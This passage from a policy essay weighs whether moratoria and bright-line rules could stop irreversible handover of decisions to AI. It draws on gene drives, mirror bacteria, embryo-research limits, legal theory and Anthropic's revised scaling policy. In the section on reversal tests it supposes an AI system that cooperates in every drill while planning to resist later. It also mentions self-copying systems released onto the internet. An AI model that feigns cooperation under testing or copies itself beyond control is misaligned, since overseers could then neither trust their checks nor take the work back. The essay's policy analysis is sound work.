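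A second gene drive could also overwrite the first. It would leave its own DNA behind, so it could restore a harmless population but not the original one. In some mathematical models, the two drives coexist or rise and fall in turn instead of the second eliminating the first. In a 2021 study, mosquitoes carrying a gene that blocks the drive's DNA-cutting enzyme stopped a drive in cages. A second drive could not reverse the damage if the first had already wiped out its target species.

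All this evidence comes from models and cage experiments. It is reasonable to treat gene drives designed to fade out more leniently than others, but not yet to assume that releasing them is reversible.

### What governments decided about gene drives

Governments considered a temporary ban on releasing organisms with gene drives at the 2018 meeting of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity. The Genetic Literacy Project reports that dozens of scientists opposed the ban, many environmental groups supported it, and it was never likely to pass because the convention works by consensus. Grens reports in *No Ban on Gene Drives* that countries instead agreed to judge projects case by case and involve local communities. The wording was vague enough for both sides to claim some success. The United States, home to much of the research, has never joined the convention.

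In October 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and private organisations, voted on a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species. Members rejected it and adopted a policy that observers read as support for case-by-case decisions, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology*. IUCN votes do not bind governments, though they can influence what conservation bodies will fund.

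The UN talks moved on to the broader subject of synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms. Countries had agreed in 2018 on the need to scan regularly for new developments. Third World Network reports that they did not set up a process for this until 2022, and that the expert group they created then assessed five topics, including gene drives and vaccines that spread by themselves among wild animals.

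By August 2026, countries disagreed about whether to keep an expert group on synthetic biology. The Convention on Biological Diversity's draft decision, *Synthetic biology* (2026), includes one option to set up a new group and another to declare it unnecessary. Square brackets mark the disputed text, including a clause that would either "remind" or "urge" countries to take a precautionary approach. The operative paragraphs propose no ban on gene drives. The attached action plan, which would be voluntary, recommends both precaution and case-by-case assessment.

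Third World Network, which is critical of the technology, wrote that countries had left major differences to be settled at their October conference in Yerevan. The conference adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms. The Convention on Biological Diversity's announcement, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), lists both but does not describe their terms.

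Unlike a moratorium, case-by-case assessment can let good projects go ahead while stopping bad ones. But it needs people who can tell them apart before release, and a country that approves a gene drive may be deciding for its neighbours too. An individual country can also stop a project without a treaty. In August 2025, Burkina Faso halted the work of Target Malaria, a research group that hopes eventually to use gene drives, shortly after the group released modified mosquitoes that did not carry one.

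### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. None exists, but Glickstein (2026) writes in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to make one in the next 10 to 30 years.

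A mirror bacterium would be dangerous because immune systems, digestive enzymes and the viruses that kill bacteria all depend on the shapes of molecules, so they might fail against it. It could then multiply in soil, water, plants and animals with very little to stop it. The removal rate $d$ in the model of recall would be close to zero.

Sceptics argue that a mirror bacterium would struggle to feed itself, because most sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong handedness for it. However, some nutrients have no handedness, and ordinary bacteria can grow on them. The only conclusive experiment would be to make the organism, so this is a case where learning by doing is unacceptable.

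In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders should refuse to support work with that goal. Some of them had been working towards a mirror cell, and one, Kate Adamala, gave up her project. Scientists rarely campaign against a field they were helping to create, so this is unusual evidence of sincerity.

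Limits on mirror life are still mostly proposals. In June, Cara (2026) wrote in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some scientists were pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions. In a November guide for policymakers who might be new to the subject, Glickstein described the policy discussions as emerging.

In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that pretty much everyone opposes the final step. Ireland adds that preventing it is nonetheless proving harder than people might expect.

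One difficulty is deciding which steps toward a mirror cell to ban. Mirror molecules could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and the 2024 warning did not oppose making them. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would produce such medicines efficiently, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell. Banning mirror ribosomes would therefore mean giving up useful drugs. Banning only living mirror cells would leave very little time to act, because many laboratories may by then be one step away from making them.

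### What made these lines workable

| | Forbidden or disputed act | Why people thought it irreversible | Whom the limits bound | What ended or weakened them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Certain experiments with bacteria | Bacteria might escape and multiply | At first everyone, by consent; later, those with NIH money | Evidence of safety, helped by commercial interest |
| Heritable editing | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Descendants inherit the change | People in countries with a ban | One scientist's breach; now start-ups |
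| Gene drives | Releasing an animal that carries one | The drive spreads through a species | Countries in the UN convention, loosely | Countries never agreed to a moratorium |
| Mirror bacteria | Making a living mirror cell | Nothing might be able to kill it | Nobody by law, but funders and scientists by choice | Nothing yet, though useful research leads towards it |

In each case, people could name a physical act that would cross the line, such as placing an embryo in a womb or letting a mosquito out of a cage. Investigators may have trouble finding out whether someone has done it, but they rarely have to argue about whether it counts.

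The number of people able to do the prohibited work was also small at first. Suppose each capable group has a 0.1% chance per year of ignoring a moratorium. The chance that at least one does so within ten years is about 5% with five groups and over 99% with 500, even though each group is just as responsible. Editing an embryo takes equipment that many fertility clinics have or could buy, while building a mirror cell would take skills that very few laboratories have. A moratorium on mirror bacteria should therefore be easier to maintain for now than one on embryo editing, but become harder to maintain as the skills spread.

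Scientists also gave up little money by waiting. In 1974 there was no biotechnology industry, and most of the researchers worked at universities on public grants. In *Nature* in 2008, Berg doubted that the same approach would work for newer disputes, partly because so many scientists by then had commercial interests. Such interests may now be growing in embryo editing too.

Each ban also left a useful alternative open, which made it much easier to accept than a ban on the whole field. Doctors could still treat patients with somatic editing, and chemists could still make mirror molecules. After Asilomar, scientists could resume most of their experiments if they took precautions.

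### How AI succession compares

AI succession shares some of these features. Only a handful of companies can train the most capable AI systems, because training requires very large numbers of specialised chips, and governments can find large data centres more easily than small biology experiments. A moratorium on training above a certain scale would therefore bind only a small group, though far more people can use such systems or run published ones.

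Some candidate steps also involve a specific, identifiable act. Publishing a model's weights, or connecting a self-copying system to the open internet, is quite similar to releasing a gene drive. Giving AI systems the vote would take a law, and launching a million AI companions with lasting memories would take a product release. Biology offers the most encouragement for a moratorium on these steps.

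The other candidate steps involve no single act comparable to implanting an embryo. A government might delegate its decisions over thirty years, a profession might stop training newcomers, or a public's values might drift. Recombinant DNA would be a closer precedent if the danger had come from the accumulation of individually harmless experiments, but the scientists at Asilomar did not have to write a rule for that kind of risk.

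AI companies already earn billions of dollars a year from systems that write software, answer questions and run office tasks, and they expect to earn far more from better ones. Governments also want AI for their armies. The biologists who called for a moratorium in 1974 were not asking investors or generals to give up anything on this scale.

The dangerous act is also harder to separate from the useful one in AI than in gene editing. A somatic treatment works without anyone making an edited baby, but the AI system that manages a firm's accounts could be the same one that later manages the firm. Developers might offer narrower systems as the equivalent of somatic editing, as Ord suggested for the long reflection, but these would have to be good enough that customers didn't go elsewhere for general ones.

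Biologists depend on outsiders for money, materials, ethical approval and publication. NIH could enforce its guidelines because it paid for the work. A large AI company pays for its own research and doesn't need a journal's permission to publish its results or sell its product, so a legislature would have to create most of the enforcement powers that NIH already had.

### Success or luck

The strongest evidence that these moratoria worked is that people could have crossed the line and did not. In 1974, several laboratories could have done the deferred experiments and had good reason to want the results, but they waited. The basic tools for editing embryos have been available for over a decade, yet the only publicly confirmed births from edited embryos are the three from He Jiankui's experiments. In both cases, a shared norm seems to have held back ambitious, competing people with very little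 policing. Asilomar also shows that people can loosen a moratorium gradually as they learn more.

The good outcome of recombinant DNA research is weak evidence that the precautions worked, because the standard bacteria turned out to be much safer than people had feared. If they had been as dangerous as the worst fears of 1974, the same containment might have failed. The Soviet weapons programme also shows that a norm among open laboratories may not reach secret ones. Nobody stopped He Jiankui before the gene-edited babies were born. Gene-drive organisms have stayed in cages largely because developers have not finished them, and nobody can yet make mirror bacteria.

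The absence of disaster is therefore weak evidence that the restraint was effective. Suppose each of the four technologies had a 95% chance of causing no disaster so far without restraint, and a 99% chance with effective restraint. Someone who initially thought it 50% likely that the restraint was effective should raise that to only about 54% after seeing no disaster from any of the four.

The cases of deliberate waiting are better evidence, but people gave up less in them than they would under a succession moratorium. The scientists of 1974 expected a meeting within months, while the long reflection might last centuries. Couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually avoid it by testing embryos, so few need editing. A patient who expects a good AI successor to cure her has no such substitute, and a company that expects its rival to build one has little reason to believe that the wait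 will be brief. I think the precedents support a moratorium on particular acts, such as releasing a self-copying system, if it starts before many people can do them and leaves most useful work alone. They give much less reason to think that people would hold back from a profitable technology for as long as the long reflection might need.

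## Fixed rules and gradual slides

Reliance on AI grows gradually, without a single act to prohibit like implanting an edited embryo, so anyone drafting a law to limit it has to choose the stopping point. A ban on AI systems sentencing criminals is a bright-line rule, because one simple fact shows whether it has been broken, whereas a ban on "excessive reliance" on AI in the courts is a standard, because someone has to weigh the circumstances of each case.

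### When a rule costs less than a standard

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguished rules from standards by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers decide what a rule forbids before people act, while a court decides what a standard forbids afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write, because lawmakers have to investigate the subject in advance, while a standard takes more work to use, because people have to guess what a court will say and the court has to investigate later.

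Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper depends largely on how often it will be applied. Suppose a rule costs £10 million to write and £1,000 each time somebody applies it, while a standard costs £1 million to write and £10,000 each time. The rule is cheaper if it is applied more than 1,000 times. By this test, a rule suits everyday delegations, such as letting an AI system decide benefit claims, while a standard suits something that may happen only once, such as a treaty giving an AI system authority over a country. Lawmakers who wrote a rule for such treaties in advance would waste effort on versions nobody ever proposed.

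Irreversibility weakens the case for a standard even when the act is rare. A court that condemns a step after the event can order compensation, but it can't recall a system that has copied itself around the world. Legislators could require a licence for each step, so that officials apply the standard before the step is taken. But the applicants would usually know more about the AI system than the officials, and would lose money if the officials refused.

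Kaplow treats a law's complexity as a separate matter. A tax code can run to thousands of pages and still consist of rules. A simple rule forbids some harmless acts and permits some harmful ones. Lawmakers can reduce both errors by adding detail, but a more detailed rule takes longer to write and is harder to learn.

### Lines that hold because people expect them to

The economist Thomas Schelling gave a different reason for drawing a conspicuous line. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Each person expected the other to think of the station, even though it has no special merit as a meeting place. Such a choice is now called a Schelling point.

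Schelling thought that limits in war work in a similar way. Two enemies can both recognise a rule against any poison gas without discussing it. If they try to permit some gas, they have to agree on how much, where and against whom, and no amount stands out. Once one side has used a little, neither has an obvious place to stop. The line at zero may be arbitrary, since a small amount of gas might do less harm than ordinary shells, but crossing it destroys an expectation that was restraining both sides.

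Suppose an AI company earns 10 if it and its rival both respect a line, and 7 if it crosses alone and customers object. If the rival crosses, the company earns 4 by crossing too and nothing by respecting the line. It should respect the line if it thinks the probability that the rival will do so is above 4/7, or about 57%. A conspicuous line helps by raising that probability. But if crossing alone earned 12, the company would do better by crossing no matter what it expected the rival to do, and only a penalty could deter it.

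Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) contains a comic example of an arbitrary line. A professor persuades the Erewhonians that machines are evolving and will gradually enslave the people who depend on them. They agree to destroy recent inventions, then spend several years arguing about the mangle, a machine for pressing laundry that is popular with washerwomen. They finally rule that the mangle is dangerous and destroy every invention of the past 271 years, just long enough to include it. The ban is still in force centuries later, when the narrator gets into trouble for carrying a watch.

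An invention's age is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, so the Erewhonian cutoff of 271 years bans harmless watches but allows any weapon 272 years old. The rule is easy to apply, because a historian can date a machine without having a view on whether machines evolve. But 271 doesn't stand out from the numbers around it, so anyone who wanted to save the mangle had only to argue for a slightly smaller number, and in the novel civil wars follow the settlement. A 30% limit on the share of a ministry's decisions that AI may make would have the same weakness. A rule that no AI system may vote would be easier to defend, because it is so unclear where the next limit would be if that one were relaxed.

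### Steps that are each worth taking

People might need a line even if nobody else is tempting them to cross it. The philosopher Warren Quinn showed why in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) describes Quinn's puzzle, in which a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body at one of 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000. Neighbouring settings feel exactly alike to him, but the high ones are excruciating.

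Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower one. Moving from 0 to 1 brings him $10,000 and causes no pain he can notice, so he prefers 1 to 0. He prefers 2 to 1 for the same reason, and so on up to 1,000. By then he has $10 million and is in agony, and he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

His preferences are circular, so numbers can't represent how good each setting is for him. Every step would have to raise the number, which would put setting 1,000 above setting 0, but he thinks setting 1,000 is far worse.

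Quinn's solution was that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. But suppose he planned to stop at 200 and has now reached it. Setting 201 would feel the same and earn him another $10,000, so by his own preferences he should ignore the plan. Defenders of the solution have to explain why a past decision should outweigh what he wants now.

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman start from the fact that many projects, such as living a life free of serious pain, have no definite moment of completion. Too many steps up the dial will ruin that project, though no single step does. On their view, someone with such a project can reasonably turn down a step that looks attractive by itself, because he has to consider what his choices add up to. Critics reply that this may be only the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing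 one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else.

Another solution is to deny that every step is worth taking. Suppose the pain at setting $n$ is as bad for him as losing $20n^2$ dollars. He does best by stopping at 250, where he is $1.25 million better off than at the start. At 500 the pain cancels out all the money, and at 1,000 he is $10 million worse off. The first step past 250 earns him $10,000 but adds pain as bad as losing $10,020. He couldn't feel a net loss of $20, but it is real, and each later step brings a larger one.

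If that is right, the self-torturer's mistake is to compare each setting only with the one before. He would do better to compare it with 0, which the device lets him do every week. A legislature could likewise judge each new use of AI against how the country ran in a fixed year, such as 2026, instead of the previous year. But this comparison gets harder with time, because a country can't briefly return to its earlier state as the self-torturer can return to 0.

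Reliance on AI may also differ from the dial in a more basic way. Quinn stipulates that the top setting is terrible, whereas supporters of handover think the last steps could be the best ones. The puzzle shows only that the appeal of each step is no evidence of whether the final result will be good.

### How one step brings on the next

In politics, unlike in the puzzle, taking one step often makes the next more tempting. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh classified the ways this can happen in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, a 2003 law review article.

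One step can lead to another by making it cheaper. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June* asks whether someone who accepts gun registration but opposes confiscation has reason to oppose registration too. Registration could make confiscation cheaper, since the police would know who owned the guns. Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a ministry would have to pay £10 million to put its records into a form that an AI system could use, and £1 million more for each job it then handed over. Handing over tax return checks is worth £12 million to the ministry, so it spends the £11 million. Handing over asylum rulings is worth only £3 million, which would not have justified converting the records, but now that they are converted it costs only £1 million.

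One step can also lead to another by changing people's attitudes. People who see a law tend to assume that the reasons for it are sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. Volokh adds in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* that the effect depends on what people think the law's reason was. The case for using AI in other courts becomes stronger if the public believes that one court uses it because AI is fairer than judges, but changes little if the public believes that the court only wanted to clear a backlog of parking fines. Legislators could therefore limit this effect by writing a narrow reason into the law, though they can't control what people remember.

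A step can also change which proposals look moderate. While a country has no ban on handguns, a total handgun ban looks extreme beside a ban on small, cheap ones. The Volokh Conspiracy explains that after the smaller ban passes, the total handgun ban becomes the middle option between the existing law and a ban on all firearms. Similarly, letting AI systems amend bills may sound radical today but moderate once they draft every bill.

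Some advocates count on these effects. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, whom Volokh quotes, wanted a total gun ban and supported a ban on assault weapons mainly because it would prepare the public for more. A supporter of handover could promote AI advisers for the same reason.

A slide can even happen when nobody changes their mind. Volokh gives the name "multi-peaked preferences" to cases in which some people like a compromise less than either extreme. Suppose a parliament divides into three equal groups over who should decide asylum claims:

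| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious users | AI advises officials | Officials alone | AI alone |
| Enthusiasts | AI alone | AI advises officials | Officials alone |
| Sceptics | Officials alone | AI alone | AI advises officials |

The sceptics like the compromise least because they think the public would be paying officials to approve whatever the AI system recommended. A proposal to let AI advise officials passes by two to one. A later proposal to drop the officials passes by the same margin, because the sceptics join the enthusiasts. Yet two thirds of the members prefer officials alone to AI alone. Like the self-torturer, the parliament has preferred each step but ended with an option it likes less than its starting point, although each member's own preferences are consistent.

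If the parliament could still vote to return to officials alone, the motion would pass, so the slide would not be permanent. It would become permanent if the officials had retired and nobody had trained replacements.

Lower costs are probably the mechanism that matters most for AI, because clean records and staff who are used to AI serve many purposes at once. The effects on attitudes are plausible, but Volokh's examples come mostly from gun laws and similar disputes. Each delegation can make the next one easier, but it can also make going back harder through loss of skill, which his mechanisms leave out. None of this makes a slide inevitable, since countries have registered guns for decades without confiscating them. The same mechanisms could also extend a moratorium far beyond what its supporters wanted.

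### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Many countries have for decades held to a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory. After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation in 1978, the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to propose rules for the technology. The committee recommended the limit in 1984, counting the days from fertilisation.

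The committee based its limit on the primitive streak, a thickening that appears at about 15 days and marks where the body's main axis will form. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is arguably not yet one individual. But the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists proposed 17 days, when the nervous system starts to develop, and three members of the committee opposed research on embryos altogether. Warnock later defended the choice of a number partly by saying that everyone can count to 14.

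Britain's Parliament put the 14-day limit on embryo research into law in 1990. About a dozen countries later did the same, and others adopted it as a guideline. For most of that time the limit did not restrict scientists' work, since they could not keep embryos alive for much more than a week. In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York reported that they had grown embryos for 12 to 13 days. They ended the experiments because of the limit.

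Scientists then began to argue for changing the 14-day limit on human embryo research. The main organs begin to form in the third and fourth weeks, and studying embryos at that stage might explain some miscarriages and birth defects. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research took longer experiments off its list of forbidden research without setting a new limit. It asked for public discussion first and left the decision to each country's laws and reviewers. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator did the same in 2024. Changing the British limit would take an act of Parliament, and it was still 14 days in 2025.

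Supporters of bright lines can point out that Parliament kept the 14-day limit both when it allowed embryo research for more purposes in 2001 and when it allowed some human-animal embryos in 2008. The limit also reassured enough people for research to go ahead at all, and the scientists of 2016 stopped their experiments when they could have continued.

For 32 years, however, nobody had to give anything up to obey the limit. Within five years of the first experiments to come near it, the main professional body had stopped treating it as absolute. Openly debating a limit is different from gradually sliding past it, and there may be good reasons to extend this one. But a moratorium on AI succession would have to last while crossing the line was possible and profitable, and the 14-day limit has been in that position for only a few years.

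### Anthropic's promise to pause

The AI company Anthropic went through a similar sequence much faster. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set the safeguards required at each level of model ability. The company committed to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. In February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped that commitment.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and stronger models were available before longer studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and the company doubted that it could meet the highest security requirements alone.

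The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the argument that if one developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at that level can make a strong case that their own models are safe. It also publishes regular risk reports and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

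Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, explained one reason for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that declaring a model to be over one of the higher lines could have been extremely damaging to the company, and that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models fell short of it. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but the prospect of such damage can distort the judgement of whoever has to decide whether a model has crossed a line.

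Critics mostly attacked the broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed that announcing the change was better than silently breaking the commitment later. But he argued that people had relied on it, and that future promises from any AI company would be less credible as a result. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company. Habryka also thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warned of a cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which leads companies to loosen their commitments further.

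The promise had never been as firm as many people believed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, notes that the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version also let it do so if a rival was about to reach the same level without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely, and they came to prefer that the company say so rather than keep a commitment nobody would honor. They still worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will weaken theirs and offer nothing in return.

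The dispute continued in November 2026, when *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, accused Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic did weaken them, but "quietly" is unfair because the company announced the change and explained it at length.

Twelve days later the company did delay a model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it put off the first stage of training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No rule required the delay. Amodei called it substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but argues for slowing down. He also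 wants legislation that would block the training or release of models above certain levels of ability unless safety had improved to match.

So a company can hold back without a clear threshold, but it chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time. Amodei's proposal for legislation fits companies' economic incentives better than the 2023 promise did, because a law would bind rivals too. It could still be unclear whether a company had crossed a threshold. One of Anthropic's current thresholds is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Ortutay reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speed-up came from AI. That sounds close to the threshold, but the two measures use different baselines,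 and lawyers could argue for a long time about whether Anthropic had crossed it.

### Three objections to bright lines

A bright-line rule can be expensive because it forbids some harmless acts. Suppose ministries propose 100 delegations to AI. Two would be irreversible disasters, and the other 98 would each be worth £5 million. A rule against all of them prevents both disasters but gives up £490 million. A panel that judges each case approves 90% of the harmless ones, worth £441 million, and stops 80% of the disasters, so on average 0.4 disasters get through. The panel does better than the rule unless a disaster would cost more than about £1.1 billion.

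If commercial pressure means the panel stops only half the disasters, the figure falls to £441 million. Karnofsky's account suggests that such pressure exists even inside a company whose staff care about safety. The objection to bright lines therefore holds for moderate harms, but for very large ones it holds only if somebody can protect the panel from the people it regulates.

People can also follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Scientists can now use stem cells, without an egg or sperm, to make structures that closely resemble an early embryo, and countries disagree on whether the 14-day limit covers them. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to employ human approvers, which would get around a ban on fully automated decisions in the same way. Legislators can back up a rule with a standard. British law already combines two tests by requiring researchers to stop at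 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. A company that expects a court to look at substance gains less from evasion, but honest companies also become less sure of what the law allows.

The remaining objection is that drawing a line makes everything short of it look safe. Volokh's point about attitudes supports this, since people may read a ban on AI judges as approval of AI that advises judges. Karnofsky came to think it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that comes early enough to prevent serious danger but late enough to persuade governments to act. Lighter duties below the line, such as reporting each delegation and testing whether staff could take the work back, would make it clearer that the danger builds gradually. They would also give officials the kind of record the self-torturer needed but didn't keep, showing how far the country had moved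 from its starting point.

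## Whether the line can be drawn in advance

A law on AI succession has to come early to do any good, before anyone has seen the systems it governs. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its effects. By the time they discover them, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British Royal Commission early in the twentieth century thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads, and nobody asked it whether people should build cities around them.

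Legislators may know enough about dependence on AI to act and still fail to do so, as happened with leaded petrol. Doctors warned against it in the 1920s, soon after American companies began adding lead to petrol, but Algeria, the last country to stop selling it for cars, did so only in 2021.

Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. A moratorium on irreversible steps partly follows this advice, because its drafters have to estimate what reversing a step would cost, not predict all of the step's effects. But that cost can change over time. The grid operator in the earlier example could train a new human staff for £400 million this year, but might need several times as much once the people who could teach them have retired.

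### Warning signs before a threshold

The cost of going back can also jump. In the murky lake, the last unit of phosphorus looked like all the others until the water changed. Ecologists have tried to detect such thresholds in advance by watching how a system recovers from small disturbances, since it should recover more slowly as a threshold approaches. Suppose a share $a$ of any disturbance to the lake is left after a week, and random shocks with variance $\sigma^2$ arrive every week. The variance of the lake's condition is then

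$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-a^2}$$

If half of each disturbance is left after a week, the variance in the lake's condition is 1.3 times that of the shocks. If 90% is left, it is 5.3 times. Growing fluctuations can therefore be a warning that the lake is recovering more slowly.

Watching for warning signs has worked in lake experiments. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake in Michigan, and reported in 2011 that the signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. Members of the same group later fertilised the lake and stopped when the signs appeared, and the algal bloom died back.

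The signals have done much worse on lakes that nobody was manipulating. In 2023 Duncan O'Brien and colleagues tested them on plankton records from around the world and found that most did no better than chance. Few of the abrupt changes were of the kind the theory describes. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings had already criticised testing signals on past collapses, because some systems collapse by chance and their records can show the same signs. Such tests therefore make the signals look more reliable than they are.

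Even a fairly good signal would raise many false alarms. Suppose 5 ministries out of 100 are close to losing the ability to work without AI. A signal that catches 4 of them and wrongly flags a fifth of the others will raise 23 alarms, of which 19 are false.

Reliance on AI at least causes small disruptions that people can measure. A ministry could record how long its staff take to resume work each time an AI system goes offline. If that time rose from an hour to a week over several years, the ministry would be losing its ability to work without the system. But such records would not help people predict a sudden loss, such as an operator scrapping its last manual controls in one afternoon.

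### Four kinds of line

Since nobody can count on a warning, a drafter has to draw the line in advance. The drafter could list forbidden acts, cap capability or computing power, require proof that people can undo a step, or grant permission in stages, each of which expires. All of these approaches would have difficulty with an AI system that runs a national power grid, because it might save a great deal of money and still leave the country unable to do without it.

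A law could list control of a national grid among the steps forbidden to AI systems, but grids have used automatic equipment to balance supply and demand for decades. If the law exempts that equipment, the operator can call its new AI system an upgrade. If the law forbids only systems that act without human approval, the operator can employ someone to approve 200 instructions an hour.

A ceiling applies to an AI system regardless of its job. The usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the system, which inspectors can estimate from the chips and time the developer used. A system that only schedules power stations might be small enough to stay below the ceiling, yet it could run the whole grid, while a much larger model that answered customers' letters would be above it. Testing the system's abilities would not solve this, because a system can become irreplaceable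 without being especially capable.

Under a reversal test, the operator could use the AI system only after its staff had shown that they could run the grid without it. Electricity companies already run similar tests. Some power stations can start without outside electricity, and American companies have to test these at least every three years because they would be needed to restart the grid after a total blackout. In December 2015, after hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, engineers went to the substations and restored it by hand within hours. They could do this because the substations still had manual switches and the engineers knew how to use them.

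A successful test may not prove much about a real emergency. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, more than half of the state's units for restarting the grid had trouble at some point. Drills also test only people's competence, because an AI system that planned to resist later could cooperate in every drill.

With graded permission, a regulator might let the system run one region for two years, then three regions for another two, with each permit lapsing unless the regulator renewed it. But renewal becomes a formality if the operator has closed all its human control rooms by the time a permit runs out, because refusing would then cause blackouts and no regulator would do that. Each permit therefore has to expire while going back is still possible. In the earlier example of a profession that had stopped practising, the last five-year training course had to start by year 5, so a ten-year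 permit would expire five years too late.

The regulator could combine the last two approaches by making each renewal depend on a week of running the region by hand, preferably in winter. For the grid, this looks better than either a list or a ceiling. It requires a regulator that will withhold a permit and an AI system too weak or too confined to resist.

### What counts as a commitment in environmental law

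For more than fifty years, American officials have had to identify irreversible steps in advance. As Sunstein notes, the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposed action would involve. Congress narrowed the requirement to federal resources in 2023.

Courts then had to work out when a commitment becomes irretrievable. In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), a federal appeals court considered oil and gas leases in Montana's national forests. Under some leases, the government could still forbid any disturbance of the surface, so it could sign them first and study the effects later. Under others, it could regulate drilling but not refuse it. The court held that signing these was an irretrievable commitment, even before any drilling. A similar test would suit contracts with AI companies, if the court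 also asked whether the government could refuse in practice.

A 1973 case that Sunstein cites dealt with a problem much like Collingridge's dilemma. The Atomic Energy Commission argued that it was too early to study the environmental effects of a new type of nuclear reactor because it was still developing the technology. The court asked how soon the reactors were likely to enter commercial use, how much could already be known about their effects, how severe those effects would be, and how far the programme was closing off alternatives as it progressed. It ordered the commission to study the whole programme without waiting for individual plants.

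The act requires agencies to consider the consequences before they commit themselves, but it does not stop them from going ahead. An official could correctly report that handing a job to an AI system was irreversible and then hand it over. The act also covers only what federal agencies do or approve, so most private uses of AI would fall outside a law modelled on it.

### Burying nuclear waste in stages

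Engineers who plan to bury radioactive waste have worked out graded permission in more detail. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency distinguishes reversibility, the ability to go back on decisions about a repository, from retrievability, the ability to get the waste out. The agency's scale runs from a store on the surface to an underground cell, a sealed cell, a sealed group of cells and finally a closed repository. Each stage makes the waste harder to recover but the site safer if people stop looking after it.

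France has put this approach into law. A 2006 act required any deep repository to stay reversible for at least a century. A 2016 act defined reversibility as the ability of successive generations to continue the project or to reassess earlier choices and change course. The repository must open with a pilot phase in which the operator practises removing waste. Reviews follow at least every five years, and only another act of parliament can allow final closure.

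Going back is much harder if nobody planned for it. Between 1967 and 1978, operators put about 126,000 containers of waste into Asse II, a former salt mine in Germany. Because water was getting in, parliament ordered the removal of the waste in 2013. The company in charge does not expect to start removing it before 2033, 20 years after the order, although filling the mine took only 11 years.

A grid regulator could copy most of the French scheme by treating the closure of each control room like the sealing of a group of cells. But removing the grid's AI system could cut off people's power, a risk engineers don't face when they remove a container of waste. Millions of people would be relying on the system by the time of its first review.

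### Where current AI proposals put the line

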